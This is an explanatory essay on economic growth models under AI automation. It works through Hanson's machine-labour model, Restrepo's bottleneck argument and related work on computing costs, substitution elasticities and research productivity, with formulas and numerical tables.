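Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1%. Hanson's exponents add up to less than 1, so output less than doubles when every input doubles. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, get the same effect in a simplified version of his model by adding a fixed supply of land. On that reading, each exponent is also the share of income that goes to its input, and the rest goes to the owners of land and other fixed resources.

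Labour is the sum of people *H* and machine labour *U*:

*L* = *H* + *U*

One unit of machine labour does the same work as one person, so the two are perfect substitutes. Ordinary computers and machine labour both cost *P* per unit, and this price falls at a steady rate *p*. Other capital always costs one unit of output. Each year the economy divides its output between consumption, new capital and new computers. Population grows at a rate *n* and general technology at a rate *a*, whatever happens in the economy.

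### What makes machine labour worth buying

Investors put their money wherever it earns most, which evens out returns. Suppose they want 10% a year. A $1,000 machine tool that keeps its value has to earn $100 a year. A $1,000 computer that loses value at 35% a year has to earn about $450, of which $100 is the investor's return and $350 makes up for the loss of value. In general, if investors want a return *I*, a computer with price *P* that loses value at rate *p* must earn (*I* + *p*)*P* a year.

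Hanson assumes that *I* stays constant while growth is steady. Each unit of other capital earns β*Y*/*K*, which stays constant only if *K* grows as fast as output. Each ordinary computer earns γ*Y*/*M*, which has to fall along with the computing price, so the number of computers grows at the growth rate of output plus *p*.

Before there is any machine labour, a person earns α*Y*/*H*. At first this is far less than a machine worker would have to earn to repay its cost, so nobody builds any. But wages rise as the economy grows, and computers keep getting cheaper, so wages eventually reach the amount needed. Investors then build machine workers until a machine worker earns no more than an ordinary computer. Machine labour soon outnumbers people and grows as fast as the stock of ordinary computers, while human wages fall with the price of computers.

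Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a later version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that rising wages are enough to cause the switch to machines, even if computers don't get cheaper. If a machine that can do all human work is possible at any fixed cost, wage growth will eventually make it worth buying.

The growth rates come from the same accounting as before, in which each input contributes its exponent times its own growth. With *g* for the growth of output, the economy without machine labour has

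*g* = *a* + α*n* + β*g* + γ(*g* + *p*).

Collecting the terms in *g* gives

*g* = (*a* + α*n* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ).

After the switch, labour grows at *g* + *p* instead of *n*. Labour and ordinary computers now behave in the same way, so their exponents combine into a single computing share, γ̃ = α + γ, and

*g* = (*a* + γ̃*p*) / (1 − β − γ̃).

Population growth has dropped out, because people are now a negligible part of the workforce.

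### From 4.3% to 45%

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. He assumed that population grows 1.5% a year, general technology grows 1% a year, and the price of computing halves every two years, which makes *p* 34.7%.

Without machine labour, growth is (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7)/0.48, or 4.3% a year. Output doubles every 16 years, about as fast as world output did in the late twentieth century. With machine labour, growth is (1 + 0.27 × 34.7)/0.23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. Trammell and Korinek report the same growth rates.

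Two changes produce this tenfold jump. The numerator grows fivefold because falling computer prices now affect 27% of the economy's inputs instead of 2%. The denominator roughly halves, from 0.48 to 0.23, because the economy can now build its own labour, so less of it depends on things it can't build. Extra output pays for more machine workers, which produce more output.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gives three reasons for expecting faster growth:

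1. An economy can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. He thought this alone could easily double or quadruple growth rates.
2. The cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so once most workers are computers, the cost of making a worker falls at that faster rate.
3. A faster-growing economy uses more computers and spends more on developing them, so computers should improve faster than before.

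The formula can show how much the first two reasons matter. If machine labour existed but never got cheaper, while ordinary computers still did, growth would rise from 4.3% to 7.4%. The falling cost of machine workers adds the remaining 38 percentage points. The basic model leaves out the third reason because it fixes *p* in advance, but Hanson adds a version in which computers improve with experience and growth is even faster.

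The first reason matters more if returns diminish less. Hanson also raises all three exponents by a fifth and lowers general technological progress to keep growth before the switch about the same. Machine labour at a constant price would then raise growth to about 15%. If its price halved every two years, output would double in less than six months.

Hanson acknowledged that such growth was far outside historical experience. He argued that it should not be dismissed, because past accelerations in growth, projected forward, suggested that the world economy would double every one or two years from around 2025. He said the projection was very uncertain, and it has not come true.

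He also predicted that hardware as powerful as a human brain would become cheap at around the same date, and that prediction was more accurate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that computing equivalent to one brain costs about $15,000 per worker, including electricity. The cost would be about $150,000 if the brain performs ten times as many operations as they assume, which is within the range of published estimates. At this price, machine labour is worth buying only if the software can do the job and, for physical work, a suitable robot exists.

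### When output grows exactly as fast as computing gets cheaper

In Hanson's example output grows at 45% a year while computers get cheaper at 35%. The two rates are similar only because of the numbers he chose. Setting *g* equal to *p* in the formula and solving for the computing share gives

γ̃ = (1 − β)/2 − *a*/(2*p*),

which is about 0.24 with his other values. His own computing share is 0.27, so output outpaces the price fall. Small changes to the share make a large difference:

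| Computing share γ̃ | Fixed share, 1 − β − γ̃ | Output growth, % a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 11 | 6.2 years |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 26 | 2.6 years |
| 0.236 | 0.264 | 35 | 2 years |
| 0.27 (Hanson) | 0.23 | 45 | 18 months |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 88 | 9.5 months |

If general technology stood still, output growth divided by *p* would equal the computing share divided by the fixed share. Output would grow as fast as computers get cheaper only if computers earned as much as land and everything else that people can't build, and there is no economic reason why those two shares should be equal.

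The real fixed share is probably much smaller than Hanson's 0.23. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If the fixed share were 5% and the computing share stayed at 0.27, the formula would give growth of 207% a year, with output doubling every four months. With no fixed share, the formula divides by zero, and growth keeps rising instead of settling at a steady rate, as Trammell and Korinek point out. Growth stays near the pace of computing only because Hanson assumes strongly diminishing returns.

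Growth also depends on *p*. AI chips have recently been getting cheaper at 40% a year, which would raise growth after the switch to 51%. Official figures for 2008–2013 show computing per dollar improving only 8% a year, and at that rate output would double about every five years. If computers stopped getting cheaper, growth after the switch would be 4.3%, the same as in Hanson's economy without machine labour.

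Total computing capacity grows much faster than output. After the switch, spending on computers is a constant share of output, so it also grows at 45% a year. Adding the 35% annual fall in computer prices gives capacity growth of about 80% a year, so capacity doubles every ten months. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise Hanson's result as growth of the same order as improvement in computing capacity, which they put at 40% a year. This is right if capacity means computation per dollar, because output growth in Hanson's model roughly tracks the rate at which computing prices fall. Total capacity always grows faster than output by *p*, the rate of that fall.

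### What counts as the price of a machine worker

In the simplest version of the model, machine workers get cheaper as fast as computer chips. Real machine workers would also need software, and many would need a body, with motors and steel that don't halve in price every two years. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for an industrial robot that does jobs such as spot welding.

In Hanson's most detailed version, hardware and software are separate, and only hardware gets cheaper quickly. The growth formula keeps almost the same form, but software counts as ordinary capital and only hardware belongs in the computing share. If hardware makes up half the cost of a machine worker, and software or robot parts with stable prices make up the rest, the computing share falls from 0.27 to 0.145 and growth after the switch falls from 45% to 26%. Output then doubles every 2.6 years.

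Better software could also raise growth. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen. If the cost of a machine worker fell that fast, growth would be well above 45%. When someone suggested on a mailing list in 1998 that intelligent machines would also help companies use their capital better, Hanson replied that a lower price of computation already covered this. This keeps the model simple, but *p* then stands for progress in both hardware and software, which have improved at very different rates.

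### A gradual takeover of jobs

In the basic model, machines suddenly become able to do any job. Hanson considers two ways people might keep some of the work.

In one of them, customers want a human for certain services, perhaps because being served by a person carries status. If such work continues to earn 5% of output, a fifth of labour's original 25%, output grows 31% a year after the switch instead of 45%, doubling every 27 months. That is slower than the price of computing falls, but seven times as fast as output grew before.

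His other version has a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where people's advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, they take over more of the range. Each job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that takes one person's job also raises the value of everyone else's work. People's wages can therefore rise for most of the process.

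Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. He assumes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75% mark as in the job at the 25% mark, that the price of computing halves every two years, and that output per person grows 22% a year.

At the border between jobs done by people and jobs done by computers, a person's wage equals the combined earnings of the computers needed to do the same work. Moving the border from 25% to 75% of jobs triples the number of computers needed. It also confines people to one quarter of the jobs instead of three-quarters, which cuts their wages to a third relative to output per person. Output per person must therefore rise ninefold relative to the price of a computer. That price falls to a quarter in four years, so output per person has to grow 2.25-fold over the same period, or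 22% a year.

The takeover itself would produce most of that growth, so little of it has to be assumed. With the shares from Hanson's simple model and a human advantage that rises smoothly from job to job, output per person would grow at about 26% a year during the takeover, which would last slightly less than four years. If output per person grew only 2% a year for some other reason, the takeover would last six years.

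The result is more sensitive to how unevenly machines perform across tasks. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compares tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea, where a small rise floods far more land on a wide plateau than on a steep coast. He expected a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were computer simulations of human brains, since these would be about as good as people at most tasks. At the same 22% growth, the change would take two years if the human advantage were equal at the 25% and 75% marks, and about ten years if it differed a hundredfold.

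In this version, gradual automation doesn't reduce the eventual growth rate. Growth is slower early on, when machines take over jobs in which people's advantage rises steeply from one job to the next, and it gets an extra boost near the end as the last human jobs disappear.

### Which assumptions matter

Hanson assumes that the economy can build capital instantly and that capital never wears out, but neither assumption is close to true. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. In that time, an economy growing at 45% a year would become about two and a half times as large.

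Erdil and Besiroglu test the effect of such delays in a different model, in which growth comes from reinvesting output and computers don't get cheaper. If the delay in investment is about as long as the economy would take to grow 2.7-fold without it, growth falls to about 60% of its rate without delays. They also find that if capital loses 30% of its value a year, the economy has to save about 40% of its output instead of 20% to keep growing at 30% a year.

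These problems matter less in Hanson's model, where long-run growth comes from the falling price of computers. If computers wear out, each has to earn more to repay its cost, but the stock still grows at *g* + *p*. The same is true if they arrive two years after investors pay for them. Delays and wear make the economy poorer at any date and postpone the switch, but they don't change the long-run growth formula. They also increase the saving the model requires, which is already very high.

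The assumption that the price of computing falls steadily is more serious, since AI chips have recently become cheaper in spurts. Hanson's *P* is the cost of making a computer, but buyers may pay much more than that when chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a surge in rental prices in 2026, with customers competing to pay $14 an hour for each of Amazon's Nvidia B200 chips. If machine labour became worth buying across the economy, demand for chips would rise far more than it has so far. Chip prices could then stay high for years, even if each new generation cost less to make per unit of computation.

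Hanson also assumes that technology advances at a rate that doesn't depend on the economy, as is common in growth economics. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found that most models used to project world output to 2100 have technology improving at a constant rate, without explaining why it improves. That is reasonable when the economy grows steadily, but much less so when growth suddenly rises tenfold. In Hanson's example, computers become about 260 times cheaper each time the economy doubles before the switch, but only 1.7 times cheaper per doubling afterwards. If progress instead depends on research spending and the number of chips made, the price of computers should fall much faster after the switch than before. But the physical limits on shrinking transistors could slow this decline, and the model doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

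The most important assumption is the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which plentiful computers can make up for a shortage of other inputs and the computing share never changes. Trammell and Korinek explain that if the elasticity of substitution were below 1, that share would shrink as computers got cheaper, and the slowest-growing input would eventually determine the growth rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and human labour in the United States. If computers and other capital combined with an elasticity of 0.45 after machines replaced workers, and computers got cheaper at 35% a year, computers' share of income relative to other capital's would halve in under four years. Growth would fall from 45% to 29% in that time and then keep falling. At 0.87, the same slowdown would take about 15 years. These estimates may be a poor guide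 to machine labour, because they describe how capital combines with people. Computing's share of US income has been roughly stable since the 1980s, which fits an elasticity near 1 better, but that evidence comes from an economy in which computers did only a small part of the work.

A low elasticity would also change the case in which people keep 5% of output. As machine-made goods became abundant, customers would spend a growing share of their income on work only people could do, and that work would increasingly hold back growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a later model that separates hardware from software. In that model, long-run growth is proportional to the growth of computing and robots under full automation, but under partial automation it depends on how fast people become more productive at the tasks machines can't do.

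## If computers can do all essential work, output grows with computing capacity

Hanson's growth rate depends on the income shares he assumes. Restrepo shows, without assuming particular income shares, that output keeps pace with computing capacity once computers can do all essential work. His proof covers any production function with constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. If computers can do every job, an economy with twice as many computers can do twice as much of everything. Most of the difficulty is in working out what happens when people keep some of the jobs.

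### The model

Restrepo divides the economy into many kinds of work. People or computers can do each kind, and the amount that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is the number of people doing it, *Q* is the computing capacity devoted to it, and α is now the amount of computing that matches one person. If α is 4, four units of computing do the work of one person. If nobody knows how to make a computer do the job, α is infinite. Better algorithms lower it. Total output depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work. The number of people is fixed, and the economy divides its total computing capacity among the jobs.

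The model has two premises:

1. For every kind of work, α eventually becomes finite and settles at some positive level. Restrepo calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.
2. Total computing capacity grows without limit.

The first premise is about what is possible, so it can hold even if a job's α is so high that nobody would ever use a computer for it. For physical work, Restrepo treats capacity as a bundle of computing and energy, and assumes that computers can control whatever machines the job needs. He also thinks that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines a program that matches the best therapists, has perfect information about the patient and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human therapist.

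The second premise can't be literally true, but the results only require computing capacity to become very large. Restrepo cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second. If it doubled every two years from about 10^22 today, it would reach that level in a little over 200 years.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics and national security. He calls work supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work and the value of one more unit of it both stay below some ceiling. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer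 support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

He offers these lists only as illustrations, and some entries are doubtful. For example, people in an economy with a thousand times as many contracts would probably want more judges.

The definition of a bottleneck also includes some work the economy could do without. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between live concerts and everything else is 2. The economy could manage without concerts, so they are not a weak link. But if musicians give the same number of concerts while output rises a hundredfold, one more concert becomes ten times as valuable, and its value keeps rising with output. Concerts are therefore a bottleneck, as they would be at any constant elasticity short of perfect substitution. Work is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people would pay for more of it, however rich they became.

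In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, Benzell and Fradkin suggest a narrower reading of "bottlenecks" as jobs with an elasticity of 1 or less. Fradkin attended the conference where Restrepo presented the paper, and says the word confused people there too. Attendees used it for small steps that still need a person, such as giving an AI system a bank account number.

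### Why computers take over every bottleneck

Once computers can do every job, the economy could divide its computing equally among all the jobs and use no human labor. This would be wasteful, but doubling computing capacity would still double the amount of each kind of work, and so double output. The best plan would produce at least as much, which proves that output must grow without limit as capacity does.

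Now suppose that only people do some bottleneck job. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of work can't keep growing, and its value must rise without limit. The cost of using computers instead is α times what a unit of computing could earn elsewhere. That cost doesn't rise without limit, because once algorithms have settled, adding capacity never makes a unit of computing more valuable. Eventually the work is worth more than the computing needed to do it, and computers start doing it. Only supplementary work can therefore stay exclusively human for good.

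Once computers do at least part of every bottleneck job, a person in one of those jobs saves α units of computing for use elsewhere. People then add to output in the same way as extra computers would. If all work is a bottleneck,

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is now total capacity, *A* is the output from one unit of computing, and *H* is the computing it would take to replace everyone in the work where they save the most. Any supplementary work that people keep adds a further, limited amount. Because *H* is fixed while *Q* grows, *Q* eventually makes up almost all of the sum, and output grows at the same rate as capacity. This is Restrepo's Proposition 3. People still earn wages, though a shrinking share of income, and if computers also do scientific research, output grows faster than capacity.

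### An example with bread and wine

*We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo's slides for a talk on the paper, illustrates part of the argument with bread and wine. The numerical example here uses the same goods. Suppose 100 people can each make one unit of bread or one unit of wine, and output is the square root of the product of bread and wine. One unit of computing replaces a baker, and four units replace a winemaker.

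While capacity, *Q*, is between 100 and 400 units, computers make all the bread and people make all the wine. Output is the square root of capacity times labour, √(100*Q*) or 10√*Q*, so capacity has to quadruple for output to double.

At a capacity of 400, output is 200, and four more units of computing would add 1 to output whether they made one unit of wine or baked bread. Above this level, output is higher if computers make wine as well. The 100 winemakers then count as 400 units of computing, so the economy has *Q* + 400 units to use. Output is highest when half of these go into each good, which gives (*Q* + 400)/4, so output now depends on the sum of computing and labour rather than their product.

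| Year | Computing capacity | Output if computers can make both goods | Output if only people can make wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 300 | 283 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 500 | 400 |
| 6 | 3,200 | 900 | 566 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 1,700 | 800 |
| 10 | 12,800 | 3,300 | 1,131 |

If computers can make both goods, output grows by 50% in the first two years and by 94% in the last two. Its growth rate approaches that of computing capacity as people's fixed contribution becomes a smaller share of output. If only people can make wine, output grows by 41% every two years, which is half the growth rate of capacity when both rates are compounded continuously.

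The gap widens if bread and wine are harder to substitute for each other. If computers can make only bread and the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the shortage of winemakers caps output, however much bread the computers bake. If computers can make both, output still eventually doubles whenever capacity does. So as long as computers can do all the bottleneck work, the elasticity that decided the outcome in Nordhaus's model doesn't affect long-run growth here.

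In the real economy *H* is still much larger than *Q*. Restrepo estimates that replacing one person would take between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, based on estimates for the human brain. Replacing three billion workers would then take 300 to 300,000 times the world's present capacity of about 10^22. Capacity would reach that level in 16 to 36 years if it doubled every two years, or in 6 to 14 years if it doubled every nine months, the recent rate for AI chips. Until then people would probably still produce a large part of output, and output would grow more slowly than capacity, even if algorithms for every job existed today. The brain is only a rough guide to how much computing a job needs, and better algorithms could shorten these times.

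### Why comparative advantage doesn't keep people in essential work

According to the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade by specialising in what it is least bad at. This might suggest that computers should bake the bread and people should make the wine.

In the example, all the people make wine because that is where each person's work saves the most computing. Computers make wine too. At a computing capacity of 12,800, people make 100 of the economy's 1,650 units of wine. If only people made wine, output would fall from 3,300 to 1,131, and the economy would produce 128 units of bread for every unit of wine.

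Ricardo's principle doesn't require both sides to specialise. Restrepo points out that when one country is much larger than the other, it can end up making both goods. Comparative advantage still determines which job people do, but it doesn't make the economy depend on them. If all 100 people stopped working at that point, output would fall by only 3%, to 3,200. The paper's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to this small loss. Output would fall to zero if only people could make wine.

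### Two ways to get there

The path of the transition depends on whether computing or algorithms are scarcer. If algorithms come first, firms already know how to automate a job but wait until they have enough computing to make it worthwhile. Within each occupation, computers first take over the tasks that need the least computing. Output and total wages rise smoothly. In the example, even if the algorithm for making wine existed from the start, nobody would use it until capacity reached 400.

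If computing capacity arrives before the knowledge of how to automate a job, firms automate the job as soon as someone works out how, and output jumps. Suppose nobody knows how to automate winemaking until year 8, when capacity is already 6,400. Output then jumps from 800 to 1,700. An extra unit of computing becomes four times as valuable, because computers can now make wine as well as bread. Workers who lose their last protected task this way take a sudden pay cut. After years of growing more slowly than computing, the economy briefly grows much faster.

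Restrepo says the actual path could combine a smooth transition, in which growing capacity steadily lowers the value of computing, with jumps in what algorithms can do. The surge in GPU rental prices in 2026 fits a jump better than a smooth transition. But one year of rising prices is weak evidence, since a rush to secure scarce chips could also raise prices.

Thompson and colleagues think that cost could hold back automation for a long time. They cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also expect that automating some tasks will require more computing, while automating others will require better algorithms.

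### The hardware–software framework

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, reach a similar result by dividing production into physical action and instructions. In their terms, hardware is whatever performs the action, including human muscles, machines and computers. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, including human thought. Machines can replace muscles, and programs may be able to replace thought, but instructions are a poor substitute for action. For example, a delivery firm with 100 vans gains little from hiring a thousandth driver.

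Leaving out human muscle, their production function is

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *S*)

where *K* is machines and computers and *S* is the supply of instructions. If some essential thinking has to stay human, the supply of instructions is limited by how fast people get more productive at it, and this eventually limits output too. If programs can do all the thinking, instructions stop being scarce, because copying a program onto every available computer costs almost nothing. Doubling the hardware then doubles both inputs, and output doubles with it.

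*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also considers an intermediate case, where AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others. Output rises much further than it would if AI were only a tool, but the tasks left to people eventually limit it in the same way.

So far the US economy has looked like the case in which human thought is essential. When Growiec and colleagues fitted their model to data for 1968–2019, they set the elasticity of substitution between human thought and digital software at 0.36. They chose this value to match growth, labour's share of income and relative wages rather than estimating it directly. Still, a value so far below 1 means their forecast of full automation depends on a break with the past 50 years.

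In this framework, computing capacity alone is also not enough. Hardware includes robots, vehicles and buildings, and physical capital in the US data grew by only 2.8% a year. If the stock of machines that carry out instructions keeps growing that slowly, and computers can't do without them, output can't grow as fast as computing capacity. The same applies to Restrepo's model, since his measure of capacity stands for everything computers need to do physical work.

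Forecasts from this framework depend heavily on which measure of computing they use. Growiec and colleagues expect output to double every two to three years, because they put computing growth at 20–30% a year. In the same paper, they also quote growth of 58% a year in general-purpose computing capacity since the 1980s, which would mean doubling every 18 months. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the lower range. It also specifies that output would follow general-purpose computing and robots, not the computing used to train the leading AI models, which has grown much faster.

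### Scarce resources and changing tastes

Restrepo's proof depends on constant returns to scale, which Thompson and colleagues doubt would hold. Production also needs things that neither people nor computers can readily make, such as rare-earth minerals, and doubling the number of computers doesn't double the supply of these.

How much scarce resources slow growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace them. Suppose computing capacity doubles every two years. If scarce resources always receive 5% of income, output grows at 95% of the rate of capacity and doubles every 25 months. But if their share starts at 5% and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is 0.5, output reaches ten times its initial level after eight and a half years and never doubles again.

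Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, but he doesn't model this. Growiec and colleagues assume that energy and raw materials are abundant. According to Thompson and colleagues, output would grow in full proportion to computing capacity only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. That is a much stronger condition than being able to do every job, and the definition of AGI doesn't guarantee it.

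Rising incomes also shift demand towards things like health care, education and entertainment, as Thompson and colleagues note. Restrepo's production function, however, covers every step from work to consumers' satisfaction, so constant returns imply that people with twice as much of everything are twice as well off and keep buying the same mix of goods.

This shift doesn't have to stop growth. If the people in the example came to want only wine, computers would make wine, and output would still double with capacity. It would be a bigger problem if people wanted more of what computers can't multiply, such as higher status than their neighbours, or if they felt they had enough. Thompson and colleagues add that some people would want to keep working for its own sake. Full automation would then take away something they value.

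### Work that needs a person

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since human struggle and achievement are the point of sport. Restrepo answers in his slides that art and sport have to compete with AI-generated entertainment. He adds that work with cultural value is unlikely to be a bottleneck, since its value depends so much on the culture. For example, the American football star Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia.

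This answer doesn't settle the matter. By his own definition, the work is a bottleneck if there is no limit to the value of one more match or recital, and there is no limit if people always spend the same share of their income on human performers. If computers also can't do the work at any finite cost, the first premise is false.

Benzell and Fradkin discuss a case where the price is limited. In the Jewish ceremony of *pidyon haben*, parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Benzell thinks that AI by definition can't earn this money, while Fradkin can imagine a virtual priest. Football tickets have no set price, but this payment is a fixed weight of silver, so the ceremony won't hold back economic growth unless silver becomes extremely valuable.

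*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which responds directly to Restrepo, argues that people will also have to decide what AI systems should do, verify the results and accept liability for them. Without enough human oversight, additional AI workers would produce things that only appear useful and would drain the economy's capital. However, if computers can reliably check each other's work using a finite amount of computing, verification is just another job with a high α. The objection holds only if people must do some of the checking however good AI systems become. Legal liability could plausibly stay with people, because it depends on what courts accept as well as on what computers can do.

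Thompson and colleagues also point out that fast growth may require only that computers can do a set of jobs that can sustain growth without the rest. In their example of a production function, no job is a perfect substitute for another, but all are supplementary because the value of a neglected job never rises above a fixed ceiling. Such an economy could grow forever by expanding any one job.

In that economy, sports could keep human athletes without slowing growth. With the constant-elasticity functions that economists use more often, keeping human athletes would slow growth, as jobs reserved for people do in Hanson's model. Existing data can't show which assumption is right, because no economy has been rich enough for anyone to observe how much people would pay for human work when computers make almost everything else.

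## When computing growth depends on the economy

Hanson and Restrepo each set a rate in advance: Hanson sets how fast computers get cheaper, and Restrepo sets how fast computing capacity grows. In an economy run by computers, neither rate would stay fixed, because output would pay for new computers and computers would do the research that makes later ones better. A richer economy could then increase its computing faster, so growth might never settle at computing's past pace.

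### Paying for computers out of output

Take Restrepo's economy at the point where computers do nearly all the work. Output is then about *AQ*, where *Q* is computing capacity and *A* is the output from one unit of it. Suppose a fixed share *s* of output buys new computers at a price *P* per unit. Each year the economy adds *sAQ*/*P* units to a stock of *Q* so, ignoring wear,

growth of capacity = *sA*/*P*.

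Output grows at the same rate as capacity, as Restrepo's theorem requires. But that rate doubles every time the price of computers halves.

For example, suppose a dollar's worth of computers produces $1.73 of output a year, and the economy spends 20% of its output on more computers. Capacity then grows at 34.7% a year, the rate that doubles it every two years. If the price of computers also halves every two years, growth speeds up like this:

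| Year | Growth rate, % a year | Output | Output if growth stayed at 34.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 69 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 139 | 20 | 4 |
| 6 | 277 | 1,100 | 8 |
| 8 | 555 | 3.3 million | 16 |

No real economy could follow this path for long, if only because factories take years to build. But it shows how much depends on Restrepo's assumption. If capacity grows at 35% a year while computers get cheaper at 35%, total spending on new computers stays the same in dollars. Output meanwhile doubles every two years, so the share of output spent on computers falls from 20% to 0.6% in a decade, even though computers produce almost everything. Investors would have a strong reason to buy more, since each dollar spent on computers would produce more output than the last, and growth would stay at computing's old pace only if something stopped them.

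The acceleration would stop if prices stopped falling. Growth would then stay at whatever *sA*/*P* was at that point, which could be well above or below 35%.

The other is an input that the economy can't make, such as the fixed resources in Hanson's model. In that model, each computer adds less output as computers become more plentiful, which exactly offsets the fall in their price.

Ordinary capital doesn't have the same effect, because output can buy more of it too. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, machine workers need buildings and equipment, and an economy that saves 20% of its output grows at 30% a year when the computing for one worker costs $15,000. Their formula implies growth of 49% if that cost falls to $7,500 and 79% if it falls to $3,750. Each halving of the cost multiplies the growth rate by 1.6 instead of 2.

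### Learning from experience

Computers might also get cheaper because people get better at making and using them. In a variant of Hanson's model that includes this effect, general technology rises with the economy's total past output, raised to a power φ. The price of computers falls as total past use of computers rises, with an exponent ψ.

In steady growth, the number of computers grows at *g* + *p*, the growth of output plus the rate at which prices fall. Experience with computers grows at that rate too, so *p* = ψ(*g* + *p*), which gives

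*p* = *g* × ψ/(1 − ψ).

(Hanson gives the factor as ψ alone in his text but uses the correct one in his final growth formula.) If output grows twice as fast, computers get cheaper twice as fast.

Hanson picks φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 to reproduce his economy before machine labour, with growth of 4.3% and computing prices that halve every two years. Each doubling of experience then cuts the price of computers by 46%. With his other values, output growth is

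*g* = *hn* / (0.5 − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

where *n* is population growth, *h* is the share of human labour and γ̃ is the computing share, which rises by as much as *h* falls. Because 1 − ψ is only 0.11, the computing share counts nine times over.

Small changes in automation therefore have large effects. If labour's share falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. In Hanson's main model, where computers get cheaper at a fixed rate, the same change shortens it only to 14 years. If machines took over 4% of human work, labour's share would fall to 0.24, where no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating.

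The 13-month figure is not a reliable forecast. Because the denominator is close to zero, just using the paper's rounded values of φ and ψ changes the result to about 15 months. Hanson also chose two parameters to match two growth rates, and attributed all progress in computing to experience. If some of that progress came from research that would have happened anyway, ψ should be lower.

A lower ψ still wouldn't allow steady growth under full automation. If computers take over all of labour's share, γ̃ is 0.27, and the denominator is zero even if computers never get cheaper with experience. If they do, it is negative. Hanson assumed fixed rates of progress in the rest of his paper to keep his estimates conservative.

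### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Much of the progress in computing has come from research, and the research has needed more and more people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of chips in two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper (2017) estimated that research productivity, meaning progress per researcher, fell by 6.8% a year. Moore's law continued because the number of researchers grew about as fast as their productivity fell.

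"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports the same pattern across the US economy. Since the 1930s, research effort has increased 23-fold, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At the average rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth constant.

How quickly ideas get harder to find can be expressed as a number β, the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1%. (Hanson used the same letter for something else.) In steady growth,

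growth of technology = growth of research effort / β.

The 2017 version estimates β at 3.4 for the whole economy and only 0.2 for chips. The figure for chips is low, even though they came to need 18 times as many researchers, because they improved so quickly. Research effort on chips grew by 7% a year and produced progress of 35% a year, whereas research in the whole economy grew by 4% or 5% a year and produced productivity growth of about 1.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure from the 2020 version that implies a β of about 3.1 for the economy.

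Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable agreement about what the data show, despite heated debate. The explanation is less settled. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that markets have become worse at turning new technology into productivity. If so, the β for the whole economy partly measures how slowly firms adopt inventions, and adding millions of machine researchers wouldn't speed up adoption. This objection applies less to the estimate for chips because it counts transistors instead of sales or output.

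### When computers do the research

Restrepo adds scientific research to his model by treating it like any other work. The number of human scientists is fixed, so if a constant fraction of computing goes to research, computers eventually do almost all of it. Research effort then grows at *g*, the growth rate of computing capacity, and technology grows at *g*/β. Better technology makes each computer in production more productive, so the two rates add up:

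growth of output = *g*(1 + 1/β).

If capacity doubles every two years and β is 3.1, output grows at 46% a year and doubles every 18 months. If ideas got harder to find twice as fast, output would still grow at 40%. Machine research therefore makes output grow only moderately faster than capacity.

Restrepo also calculates what share of computing should go to research. If people discount future well-being by 1% a year and value an extra dollar half as much when they are twice as rich, his formula gives 24% for the example above. The share should start higher if science has fallen behind what the available researchers and computers could achieve.

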